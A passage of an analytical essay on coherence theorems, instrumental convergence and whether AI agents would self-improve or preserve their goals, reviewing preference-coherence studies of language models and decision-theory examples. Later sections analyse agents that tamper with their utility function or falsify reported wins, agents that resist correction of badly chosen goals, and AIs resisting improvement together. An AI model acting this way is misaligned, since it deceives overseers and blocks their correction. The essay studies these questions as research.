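| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |

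The four axioms in the first row are Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and Continuity. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, to like X at least as much as Z. Independence requires an agent that prefers X to Y to prefer a chance of X to the same chance of Y, if the rest of the gamble is the same. Continuity requires that if Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

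In his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson tried to supply the missing step by constructing a money pump for each axiom. The idea is easiest to see with Independence. Many people would choose $3,000 for certain over an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, yet prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. Suppose such a person has a ticket with a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. He pays $1 to exchange it for a 25 per cent chance of entering a second draw, which offers an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. If he gets into the second draw, he pays another $1 to take $3,000 instead. He has paid at least $1 to end up with the same 25 per cent chance of $3,000 he started with.

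He could avoid the loss by planning to enter the second draw and keeping to the plan, but he would then have to act against his preference for a certain $3,000. According to Thornley, an agent whose preferences violate Completeness can avoid the loss without acting against its preferences. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume Completeness, so their success depends partly on whether Thornley is right.

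### Agents that never trade down

Thornley imagines an agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two equal piles of money would make it prefer that pile. But the agent may also have no preference between the album and the egg with a dollar. It then has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

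Such an agent could lose by trading. It might exchange the egg and a dollar for the album, and then exchange the album for the egg alone, though it would have preferred to keep the dollar. But its preferences never required it to make either exchange, and it can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and a dollar, it will not accept the egg alone, so it keeps the album.

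This policy could cause trouble if it forced the agent to choose something worse than the option it ruled out. Thornley shows that this cannot happen if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can work out its later choices in advance. Suppose the policy rules out the album because the agent gave up something better, and the only alternative is worse than the album. Then the agent gave up something better than both, which it would not have done if it had looked ahead. If the agent does not know what is coming, it may still lose, but Thornley attributes the loss to its ignorance, not its preferences.

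In the comments on Thornley's post, a critic offered a theorem about circular preferences. Suppose an agent has a price for switching between any two situations, positive if it would pay to switch and negative if it would need payment. Suppose also that no trader can make money from a series of switches that returns the agent to where it started. Then an agent that would pay to go from the first situation to the second, and from the second to the third, must demand payment to go from the third back to the first. This rules out preferences like those of Omohundro's traveller. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences, which is less than Transitivity requires. The proof also assumes that the agent has no preferential gaps, since the agent can put a price on every switch.

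By the end of the exchange, Thornley and the critic mostly agreed about the mathematics. The critic thought it unfair to accuse people of error for leaving an assumption out of an informal summary. The critic also thought that whether an AI would have goals at all was the more important question. Thornley's complaint is fair when somebody uses the theorems to predict how an unknown agent will behave, because the prediction then depends on the assumption they left out.

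An agent with preferential gaps may still have reason to act as if it had filled some of them. Suppose it cares about wealth and family history but has no rate of exchange between them. It will receive one of two equally likely offers. One adds 3 to its wealth and takes 1 from its family history, and the other does the reverse. It doesn't prefer either offer to refusing, so it might refuse whichever comes. But if it plans to accept either one, it has an expected gain of 1 on each scale, so it should prefer this plan. An agent that valued the two equally would act the same way. But this is a reason to plan ahead, which the agent can do without changing its preferences.

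Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, attributes to Yudkowsky a further argument, that optimisation will penalise agents that suffer sure losses and so eliminate those that do not maximise expected utility. Tarsney is sceptical, although he assumes expected utility maximisation in his own proofs because it is standard in the field. If Thornley is right, agents with incomplete preferences could survive selection against sure losses, provided that they never trade down.

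### What a utility function would tell us

Even if the argument showed that a capable agent would maximise expected utility, we might still learn very little about what the agent would do. Omohundro's traveller may want to be in New York on Monday, Memphis on Tuesday and Chicago on Wednesday, in which case travelling between them satisfies its preferences. With enough freedom to choose the utility function, we can describe any behaviour as maximising it. The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this point to argue that coherence does not make an agent goal-directed.

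Grace (2021) disagreed in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, using "goal-directed" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Such a force is plausible for an agent that already cares about outcomes. If the traveller wants to reach a good city by Friday and notices that it has passed through Chicago twice, it has a reason to sort out its preferences. Without such an aim, it has wasted nothing by its own standards. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) makes a restriction of this kind explicit by considering values that depend only on the state of the world at some final time. An agent with such values cannot justify a circular trip by saying that it liked the route.

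Real agents can also fall well short of ideal rationality. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's argument, points out that the expected utility theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximiser, and that Omohundro accepted that real agents can only be approximately rational. His condition that removing a fault should not take too many resources supports the modest conclusion that an agent has reason to correct inconsistencies that are likely to affect outcomes it cares about, if it can do so easily.

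### How coherent language models are

Researchers have measured the coherence of language models in several ways. Their results show how coherent training has made the models, but not whether a model would try to make itself more coherent, as Omohundro predicted.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They asked about each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some randomness. In their model, the chance of choosing x over y is

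P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of an outcome's utility, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

The fit improved with model scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle like that of Omohundro's traveller, compared with 25 per cent if the choices were made by coin toss. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

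One result from Mazeika and colleagues suggests an inconsistency that a test for cycles would miss. They offered models $1,000 immediately or a larger sum later, and found that a hyperbolic curve fit the models' choices better as the models got larger. Suppose, for example, that an agent divides any sum by 1 plus the number of months it must wait. It will choose $1,000 today over $1,500 in a month, which it values at $750. Offered the same sums in 12 and 13 months, it will choose the $1,500, but a year later it will want to switch to the $1,000. They did not test for such reversals, but the curve implies them if the model always measures the wait from the present.

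Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the finding of coherence more strictly. They took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote better and worse versions of each, making 100 "ladders" of seven steps. They then had models choose between every step and 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. As an outcome improves, a coherent model should never become less likely to choose it over the same alternative. On average, models met this standard in only 59.5 per cent of cases. Scores ranged from 10.1 per cent for a model without the usual later training to 80.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Yet when models chose between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time.

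This test is strict, since a single changed answer out of 20 can turn a success into a failure. Most curves still rose overall, so the models responded to the improvements but did not keep them in perfect order. Ajayi and colleagues found no steady improvement with scale. The middle-sized version of GPT-5.4 was more coherent than the largest, with or without reasoning. Reasoning raised the smallest version's score from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent, but lowered GLM-4.5-Hybrid's from 79.5 to 70.7.

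In both of these studies, the models chose between descriptions of outcomes and did not have to act on their choices. For *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. When the models chose which of two questions to answer, the more capable ones had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. After excluding models that strongly favoured whichever option appeared in a particular position, the correlation was −0.60, but a test based only on rank order no longer found a statistically significant trend. For choices between samples of professional work, the same exclusion left no clear trend. Wang and colleagues reasonably argue that a preference for one position is itself incoherent, but this means that part of the improvement may consist of reading both options properly rather than having better-ordered values.

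Judgments about somebody else's preferences can be inconsistent too. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six language models for numerical judgments, such as how much a person would pay for an item. In examples involving flights, apartments and hotels, they found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. These judgments are not about what the model itself prefers, so the finding matters most to people who build software that infers customers' wishes this way.

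In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured the coherence of beliefs by how much a bookmaker could win. They asked 15 models how likely a share's return was to fall within various ranges, with each question in a separate session. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 for the two together, when the total should have been 0.7833. A bookmaker who bought a third of a ticket on each smaller range and sold a third of a ticket on the combined range would gain about 0.011 whatever the share did.

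The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for the most coherent model to 0.199 for the least. More coherent models also tended to forecast more accurately, although a forecaster can be perfectly coherent while being certain of an absurd outcome. Questions that linked two shares or several days produced more incoherence, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. Adding relevant information did not always help. Telling a model how often past returns had fallen in each range made its forecasts more coherent, but showing it the company's name and a news headline made them less coherent.

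A coherent ranking of outcomes may also have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and used them to predict 94.4 per cent of held-out choices correctly. The researchers then asked the models to write competition entries, such as essays and grant abstracts, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Other models judged the entries without being told what the sponsor had promised. Entries written for an outcome the writer ranked highly won only 51.2 per cent of comparisons with entries written for one it ranked low, which is indistinguishable from chance.

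Telling the models directly to make an effort produced the better text 76.8 per cent of the time, so they could have done better work. They also did worse when the prize would fund something harmful, so they had not simply ignored the prize. Their rankings were coherent enough to predict their choices, but gave them no detectable incentive to write well. If a model does not act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly, an inconsistency in its ranking does not hinder anything it is trying to do, and Omohundro's reason for removing the inconsistency does not apply.

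## When ignorance or irrationality serves an agent's goals

An agent can often leave its beliefs or preferences incoherent without much harm to its goals. In some situations it would even do better by knowing less or reasoning badly, even if knowing more and reasoning well took no effort. The assumptions of Good's theorem fail in these situations.

In many of these cases, the knowledge is harmful only because of what other people can see, or because the agent cannot commit itself. A more capable agent might be able to keep the knowledge and avoid the harm.

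### Commitment in bargaining

Thomas Schelling, an economist, argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that intelligence, skill in debate and wealth can all weaken a person's position in a bargain. In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this, so the seller can hold out for nearly $20,000. If the buyer first makes a binding $5,000 bet with somebody else that he will pay no more than $16,000, his position improves. At a price of $18,000 he would gain $2,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would walk away. If the seller knows this, and would rather sell for $16,000 than not at all, he will accept $16,000, so the buyer gains by having made some of his own options worse.

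The seller can respond by paying the other party to the bet a small sum to cancel it, or he can act first and commit to accepting no less than $19,000. If both men commit before hearing from each other, there will be no sale.

Ignorance can work like the bet. Schelling points out that a bargainer who cannot receive messages may have an advantage, because nobody can deter him by announcing a commitment first. But the other side has to know that he can't be reached. Suppose an extortionist threatens to burn down a woman's barn, worth 80 to her, unless she pays him 50, and he has bound himself to carry out any threat he makes. If the threat reaches her, she should pay. If no message can reach her and he knows it, he has no reason to make the threat, and she saves the 50. If no message can reach her and he doesn't know it, he will send the threat, get no answer and burn down the barn, leaving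 her 30 worse off than if she had received the threat and paid.

She could also read her letters and make it obvious that she will never pay. This would deter the extortionist just as well, and she could still call the police if he wrote to her. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) lists several ways for a man to escape extortion. He could drug his brain, move somewhere conspicuously remote, have his assets legally impounded, or break the hand he uses to sign cheques. Only the first impairs his thinking. They all work by removing his power to give in, so an agent that can remove this power another way doesn't need to become less intelligent.

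The secret ballot shows even more clearly that what an agent knows is different from what others can observe. Voters know how they voted but cannot prove it to anyone, so nobody can effectively bribe or threaten them. If they could prove it, they would be easier to intimidate, although they would know no more about their own votes.

Myerson notes in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten credited Schelling with being the first to point out how much the ability or inability to make firm commitments matters strategically. Intelligence does not guarantee this ability. Schelling observed that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man, and that a man at the door who threatens to stab himself unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. An agent that becomes visibly more reasonable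 may therefore lose some of its power to make and resist threats, unless it finds a way to bind itself.

### Parfit's robbery

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) used one of Schelling's ideas to argue that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. He imagines that an armed robber breaks into his house and orders him to open a safe full of gold. Unless the robber gets the gold within five minutes, he will start shooting Parfit's children one by one. The police are fifteen minutes away.

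If Parfit opens the safe, the robber may still kill the whole family, because they could describe his car to the police. If Parfit refuses, the robber may well kill one child to show that he is serious about killing the others. But Parfit has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He drinks some and asks the robber to kill his children because he loves them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks for more. Neither threats nor torture can now make him open the safe, so the robber can only flee. The robber also has less reason to kill him, since a man in that state is unlikely to write down the car's registration number.

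While the drug lasts, Parfit may harm himself or his children, but this risk is small compared with the risk that the robber will kill them all. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality" because it is rational for him to take a drug that makes him act irrationally.

The drug protects Parfit only because the robber can see its effects. If he became irrational without showing it, the robber would go on making threats and might carry them out. Parfit also needs the drug because he has no other way to make himself unable to open the safe. If he had fitted a time lock and could convince the robber that it was real, threats would have been useless and he could have stayed rational. But the drug also makes him a less dangerous witness, which an ordinary commitment like a time lock would not.

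The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed with Parfit about the acts that follow. He held that if having a disposition is in a person's interests, acting on that disposition is rational. He also argued that Parfit's crazy behaviour is useful because it convinces the robber. Parfit (2001) answered in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* by changing the story so that the robber sees him take the drug and knows what it does. Parfit then gains nothing by beating his children or burning his manuscripts, but on Gauthier's view these acts would still be rational.

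In another of Parfit's examples, two men are stuck on a desert island, and one keeps threatening to set off a bomb to make the other his slave. The other escapes slavery by becoming someone who ignores all threats, and the threatener can see that he has changed. Then, in a momentary lapse, the threatener says he will blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The other man, still ignoring threats, refuses, and both die. Parfit thinks it was rational to acquire this disposition and irrational to act on it.

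Gauthier and Parfit agree that taking the drug is rational, which is enough to make the robbery an exception to the pursuit claim. Their disagreement matters more for judging what an agent does after changing itself than for predicting how it will change itself. But the coconut example shows why an agent should be wary of permanent changes. The drug wears off soon after the robber leaves, whereas a fixed disposition to ignore threats is still there in situations where giving in would be harmless.

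Parfit also discusses agreements that benefit everyone but require each person to act against their own interests. Suppose two neighbours each promise to spend 2 on something worth 5 to the other. If both keep their promises, each gains 3. A neighbour who could secretly break his promise would gain 5. But if others can tell that he would break it, they will not make the agreement with him, and he will gain nothing. Among people who cannot deceive each other, it is therefore better to be someone who keeps promises even at a loss.

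An agent would do even better by seeming trustworthy and cheating, if it could get away with it. Greater intelligence might make it a better liar, or might make others so suspicious that they refused to deal with it. Bostrom suggests that the agent could instead adopt honouring its earlier commitments as a final goal and let others verify that it has done so. It would then give up only the freedom to cheat, without having to limit its intelligence.

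### When everyone learns the outcome

Information can also do harm by becoming public too early. In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined an outsider who could tell a whole community which of several possible futures would occur. He concluded that the community should pay nothing to be told.

Suppose a hailstorm will strike one of two farms, with equal chance. The farm it strikes will produce 4 sacks of grain, and the other will produce 196. Each additional sack matters less to the farmers than the one before, so we can model the value of a harvest as the square root of the number of sacks. Without insurance, a farmer gets a value of either 2 or 14, for an average of 8. If the two farmers agree in advance to share the grain equally, each is certain to get 100 sacks, for a value of 10.

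If somebody announces where the storm will strike before the farmers sign the agreement, the one who is going to have 196 sacks will no longer want to share, so they will again score 2 and 14. Before the announcement, each farmer can therefore expect it to lower their score by 2, to an average of 8. Since 64 sacks also score 8, each would give up as many as 36 of their 100 insured sacks to prevent the announcement. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect.

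The announcement harms the farmers if it comes while they are still free to refuse the agreement, but not after they have signed, because the agreement then binds whichever of them turns out to be lucky. A farmer who expected such an announcement would have a good reason to sign early, and no reason to avoid the news afterwards.

One farmer could also gain by learning the news in secret. If her farm is safe, she declines to share and scores 14. If it is not, she signs and scores 10. Her average is 12, which is 2 more than if neither of them knew. Her neighbour's average falls from 10 to 6, because he shares his grain when he is lucky and gets none of hers when he is not. But if he suspects that she knows, he will infer from her willingness to sign that the storm will strike her farm. He will then refuse, and her average will fall to 8. So if she could not hide her knowledge but could prove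 her ignorance, she would do best to remain ignorant.

The 2009 blog post *social value of homo economicus* objects that Hirshleifer's conclusion contradicts common sense and depends on a perfectly economical type of person. But his argument only requires that the two farmers dislike risk and don't give away grain. The more important assumption is that neither can respond to the storm except by trading. If a warning would let the threatened farmer harvest early and save 96 sacks, the farmers would score 14 and 10 without insurance, an average of 12, compared with 10 each with insurance and no warning. If they signed the insurance agreement before hearing the warning, they would each score about 12.2.

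*The Two Faces of Information* describes the same conflict in a model of a whole economy. Public information helps people protect themselves by reacting to shocks, but it weakens the insurance market. Where market insurance works better than self-protection, information can leave society worse off even if it is accurate and free.

### "Pay for Ignorance"

In the cases so far, an agent suffers because others respond to what it knows or can do. Gallow describes a case in which somebody has already responded, by predicting what the agent will choose. The agent, a superintelligence called Sia, wants only paperclips and values each one equally.

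Yesterday we analysed Sia's program to predict whether she would give us 1 paperclip at the second stage of today's decision. If we predicted that she would, we awarded her 100 paperclips. Our predictions are never wrong, and Sia knows all of this. At the first stage, we tell her our prediction unless she gives us 90 paperclips. At the second stage, she chooses whether to give us the 1 paperclip. The table shows her overall gain or loss in paperclips.

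| What Sia does | We predicted she would give 1 | We predicted she would not |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 90, then gives 1 | 9 | −91 |
| Gives 90, then keeps 1 | 10 | −90 |
| Keeps 90, then gives 1 | 99 | −1 |
| Keeps 90, then keeps 1 | 100 | 0 |

Since we are never wrong, only four of these results can actually occur: 9, −90, 99 and 0.

Gallow supposes that Sia follows evidential decision theory, so she chooses whichever act she would be most glad to learn she had chosen. If she reaches the second stage without knowing our prediction, she gives us the paperclip, because doing so would mean we had awarded her 100. But if she knows our prediction, she would learn nothing new about the award by giving us the paperclip, and would have one fewer. She therefore keeps it, and we will have predicted that she would.

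What Sia should do at the first stage depends on how she treats her own later choices. On the orthodox view, called sophisticated choice, an agent works out what it will want to do later and chooses the best first step given that. A sophisticated Sia can see that if she knew the prediction, she would keep the single paperclip and end with 0. If she gives up 90 paperclips to remain ignorant, she will give us the single paperclip and end with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9. She therefore gives up the 90, and would give up any number below 99 to remain ignorant.

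On a less orthodox view, called resolute choice, an agent chooses the best overall plan at the start and keeps to it, even if a later step no longer looks best by itself. A resolute Sia keeps the 90 paperclips, hears the prediction, gives us 1 paperclip as planned, and ends with 99. She would not give us the paperclip if she started at the second stage and heard the prediction there, because she would have no earlier plan to keep to.

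If Sia pays at neither stage, her mistake on the sophisticated view was refusing to pay for ignorance. On the resolute view, she was right to refuse, and her mistake was keeping the single paperclip afterwards.

A sophisticated agent can get the same result as a resolute one if it can bind itself. Gallow compares this to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. If Sia could bind herself for 5 paperclips, she would end with 94 and also know the prediction. Knowing the prediction hurts her only because she cannot trust herself to follow her plan. Understanding her own mind better might help her bind herself, but getting better at calculating what is best at each moment would not.

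Gallow remarks that he could make all the same points about a causal decision theorist, who judges acts by their effects. This is true of the general difference between sophisticated and resolute choice, but a causal decision theorist would not pay for ignorance in this case. We have already made our prediction, so giving us the single paperclip can only leave her with one fewer, whether or not she knows what we predicted. She would keep it either way and end with 0, and paying 90 for ignorance would leave her with −90. She would have done better to commit herself before we analysed her program.

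In the comments on Gallow's earlier draft, a critic called this kind of problem irrelevant to instrumental convergence. Gallow replied that he had used it only to explain the two ways of choosing, and was not assuming Sia would face one. The critic is right that most decisions about whether to learn something involve no such predictor. But the example is more realistic for a software agent, because other people may be able to inspect its program or run a copy before deciding how to treat it.

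### Agents that would rather not know

An agent can also have a final goal that knowledge would frustrate. Somebody reading a detective story may want to be surprised by the ending, and somebody with an incurable illness may not want to know how long they have left. Gallow notes that Sia might prefer not to know what the future holds, and might then choose an uncertain act over one with a known result. In a more extreme case from Bostrom, a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

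In these cases the knowledge itself harms the agent, even if nobody else knows about it and the agent has perfect self-control. The agent must weigh its dislike of knowing against how useful the information would be. For example, if the dread of a bad result would make a woman's life worse by 5 units, she should decline a medical test that would improve her plans by 3 units but take one that would improve them by 8.

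Greater capability partly solves this problem, because an agent can benefit from information without knowing it. The woman could ask a doctor to consider the test result when recommending treatments but never tell her what it is. This works only if she cannot infer the result from the recommendations. An agent that is very good at drawing inferences would find it harder to stay ignorant, so its intelligence could make it worse at achieving this goal.

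Many people at risk of Huntington's disease choose not to find out whether they will develop it. The disease is an inherited brain disorder that usually begins in middle age, and a child of an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the gene that causes it. A genetic test can detect the gene long before symptoms appear. In surveys conducted before a test was available, most people at risk said they would want one. Once it became available, far fewer took it, and most people at risk go untested.

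This does not prove that the people who went untested had a final goal of not knowing. No treatment could stop the disease when the test was introduced, so some may have thought the result would not change what they did. Others may have worried about getting insurance, which is the problem Hirshleifer described, or about how relatives and employers would treat them. Some may not have known they were at risk. If an effective treatment made many more people want the test, that would suggest people had refused it partly because the result had so little practical use.

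### Ignorance in animals

Natural selection might also favour ignorance. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (Field and Bonsall, 2018) presents an evolutionary model that measures the value of information by how much it increases an organism's expected reproductive success. If observing the world uses no energy, time or other resources, the value is never negative, for the same reason as in Good's theorem. If observing uses an amount c of these resources, and what the organism observes cannot lead to a better action, the value is −c.

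Field and Bonsall describe several situations of this kind. Only one action may give the organism any chance of reproducing, as when a predator is about to catch it. The surroundings may be so constant that the organism would always observe the same thing. Or the organism may be able to notice a cue but not respond to it, or to respond to a cue that will not appear.

Field and Bonsall suggest that this could help to explain sleep. Sleeping animals respond less to their surroundings, which leaves them open to attack, so biologists usually assume that sleep serves some vital function that requires unresponsiveness. Field and Bonsall propose that unresponsiveness may have evolved first, at times when observing the world was not worth the resources it used, and that the vital functions came later. They also mention a review of experiments on whether animals update their expectations as probability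 theory requires. All but one of the species did so in simple environments, but animals often did not in complex ones, perhaps because gathering the necessary information would have used too many resources. Field and Bonsall do not test either suggestion, and they acknowledge that animals may simply find complex environments harder to learn about.

The model is about the reproductive success of individuals, so it does not show that ignorance benefits a population. Field and Bonsall leave that question for future research. They cite a study in which uninformed members helped an animal group reach a democratic decision when its informed members disagreed, but that study did not address whether staying uninformed was good for the uninformed members.

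They also argue that free information may not benefit an animal that follows a rule of thumb based on typical experience, because the information's average value may be positive while its typical value is negative. This argument is weaker, since it measures the value of an observation by comparing the animal's prospects before and after it. Suppose an animal sniffs the ground for buried food. Nine times out of ten it smells nothing, and its expected reproductive success falls from 5 to 4. One time in ten it smells food, and its expected reproductive success rises to 20 if it digs, compared with 14 if it carries on as before. Smelling nothing does not make the animal worse off, because the food was missing whether or not it sniffed. The animal therefore gains 6 one time in ten and loses nothing otherwise, so a rule of thumb that made it stop sniffing after repeatedly smelling nothing would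 reduce its expected reproductive success by 0.6.

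## The risk that an improved agent will want something else

An agent that improves itself may stop wanting what it wants now. The improvement would then make it better at pursuing something its present self does not care about. For this reason Bostrom counts preserving one's present final goals, which he calls "goal-content integrity", as another convergent instrumental goal. A chess robot that keeps wanting to win at chess will win more chess games than one that comes to prefer draughts. Goal preservation conflicts with cognitive enhancement whenever an improvement could also change what the agent wants.

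Omohundro gave the example of a book-loving agent that an arsonist tricks into adopting the goal of burning books. The agent would then work against its earlier goals. He thought agents would nearly always protect their goals, with three exceptions. An agent might have the odd goal of having a different goal. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its goals that it never expected to use. And an agent might adopt a desire to retaliate against anyone who harmed it, even at a loss to itself, and reveal this desire to deter attackers. In that last case, the agent changes its goals to serve the ones it already has, much as Parfit's drug served his.

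### How sure an agent has to be

Suppose an agent's future is worth 100 to it if it stays as it is. An improved self that kept its goals would be worth 300, and one that lost them would be worth 0. Call the probability that the improved self keeps the goals its fidelity, p. Improving has an expected utility of 300p, so the agent should improve if p is above one third. More generally, it should improve if

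p > (S − U) / (F − U)

where S is the value of staying the same, F the value of a faithful improved self, and U the value of an unfaithful one. If the unfaithful self would actively work against the agent's present goals, like the book-lover turned arsonist, U might be −300. The threshold then rises to two thirds.

| Agent's situation | Stay the same | Faithful self | Unfaithful self | Fidelity needed |
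|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much to gain | 100 | 300 | 0 | 33% |
| Unfaithful self would do harm | 100 | 300 | −300 | 67% |
| Little left to gain | 100 | 110 | 0 | 91% |
| Poor prospects without improvement | 10 | 300 | 0 | 3% |

An agent below its threshold may still have reason to find out more. Suppose fidelity is 50 per cent and an unfaithful self is worth −300. Improving at once has an expected utility of 0, so the agent should stay as it is, which is worth 100. If it could first learn for certain whether the improved self would be faithful, it would go ahead half the time and its expected utility would rise to 200, so it would accept a loss of up to 100 to learn this. Studying how its own goals work is also a kind of cognitive enhancement, and a much safer one than rewriting itself.

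Small risks add up over many rounds of improvement. If each round has a 95 per cent chance of preserving the agent's goals, the chance that they survive ten rounds is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. The agent might still be right to go through all ten. If a future self with different goals is worth 0, each round is worthwhile as long as it raises the value of a future self with the original goals by more than about 5.3 per cent. The total risk would also be smaller if the agent got better at preserving its goals as it improved. If the chance of failure started at 5 per cent and halved each round, the goals would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving however many rounds there were.

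These figures cover only the cases where an improved agent keeps all of its old goals or none of them, but it might keep some or care about them less. If it devoted half its effort to the old goals and was three times as effective, it would be worth 150 to its earlier self, compared with 100 without the improvement. People similarly choose to go to university or have children even though they expect their priorities to change.

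### Which agents would protect their goals

The threshold matters only to an agent that judges its future by its present goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out mathematically what other agents would do. In their model, each action affects the world and can also choose the agent's next utility function, which scores every situation from 0 to 1. The agent adds up its future scores, giving less weight to later ones.

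Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that would let it type a command to set its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose it now scores an average of 0.6 per step, and that if it stopped caring about chess it would score only 0.1 by its present standards. If each step counts nine-tenths as much as the one before, a steady score of 0.6 is worth 6 in total. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, which would value the command differently.

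| Agent | Goals it uses to judge the future | Foresees that it would play differently | Value of carrying on | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Those it will have then | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Those it has now | No | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Those it has now | Yes | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command, because no other future could score higher. The ignorant agent sees no difference between typing it and not typing it, so it might wreck its own goals by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent with the best possible policy will make only changes that are harmless by its original goals, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Bill Hibbard had proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly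 gains from the change.

This proof supports Omohundro's view that agents would protect their goals, but only for agents built in a particular way. A hedonistic agent has no reason to fear that improvement will change what it wants, because it only needs its later self to be satisfied. The theorem also covers only changes to the utility function, so a realistic chess agent might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

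Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly how each change would affect it, and they acknowledge that a better theory would drop this assumption. Their theorem shows that a realistic agent would want to keep its goals, but an agent without such exact knowledge could still lose them by mistake. They also point out that designers can have reason not to want an agent to preserve its goals. A realistic agent would resist attempts to correct a badly chosen goal. If its designers had built it to learn its goals gradually, it would want to stop learning and keep the goals it had.

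### Gans's economic model

An agent could also lose control of its future by creating a helper with different goals. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2017) studied this problem with an economic model called a "jungle", in which any agent can take everything from a less powerful one. An AI that wants only paperclips starts with no power there. Gans assumes that it can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that to gain power it must employ one that specialises in gaining power.

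Such a specialist would use whatever resources it could get to become more powerful. Since it would be stronger than the paperclip AI, it would take that AI's resources too, and nobody would make any paperclips. The paperclip AI can make some paperclips with what it gets by trade, so it never switches the specialist on. Gans concludes that people may be safe from the paperclip AI, because a more powerful AI would endanger it as well as them.

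The paperclip AI would, however, switch on AIs that specialise in research. In the model, these find better ways of making paperclips but gain no power, so the paperclip AI can always refuse them resources. The model therefore predicts that an AI will seek better knowledge and methods while avoiding greater power. This is a reason to expect some kinds of cognitive enhancement, but it assumes that research brings no power. A research AI that understood computer security better than its employer might be able to take whatever resources it wanted.

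Gans asks whether the paperclip AI could design the specialist to hand over what it seized. He doubts it, because the specialist could never be certain that its job was done. It would have a reason to keep running and gathering power in case more was needed, using resources that could have gone into paperclips. He leaves open whether an AI could become more powerful by itself and commit its later self to its original goals. If it could, it would have no reason under his model to hold back.

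### Salib's argument

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, wrote the first version of *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* in May 2023 and published it a year later. He found Gans's assumptions too debatable and looked for an argument that did without them. Salib begins with the usual reasons for humans to fear a more capable AI, and argues that an AI would have the same reasons to fear its own improvement. His argument runs as follows:

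1. An AI's capabilities do not determine its goals.
2. With almost any goals, a capable AI has reason to protect itself and acquire resources, even if others suffer for it.
3. Nobody knows how to make sure that a more capable AI will have the intended goals.
4. All this is as true when an AI creates or becomes the more capable AI as when humans create it.
5. An AI that can improve itself will probably recognise the danger before it knows how to remove it.
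6. AIs that want to avoid improvement could resist it, together if necessary.
7. So AIs that can improve themselves probably will not, at least until they can control the goals of the result.

The first three premises are standard in writing on AI risk, and Salib takes them as given. The fourth is less obvious because an AI seems to have an advantage over humans. Human goals are complicated and hard to state, while an AI's objective function, the formula that determines its rewards in training, is code that the AI could copy.

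Salib answers that copying the formula may only create a rival. If the formula rewards an AI for the paperclips it makes itself, a more capable AI with the same formula will want to take the first one's steel. The first AI could avoid this by making both serve one shared formula, or by retraining itself instead of building a successor. But Salib argues that its goals still would not be safe, because the goals an AI learns in training may differ from the formula that trained it.

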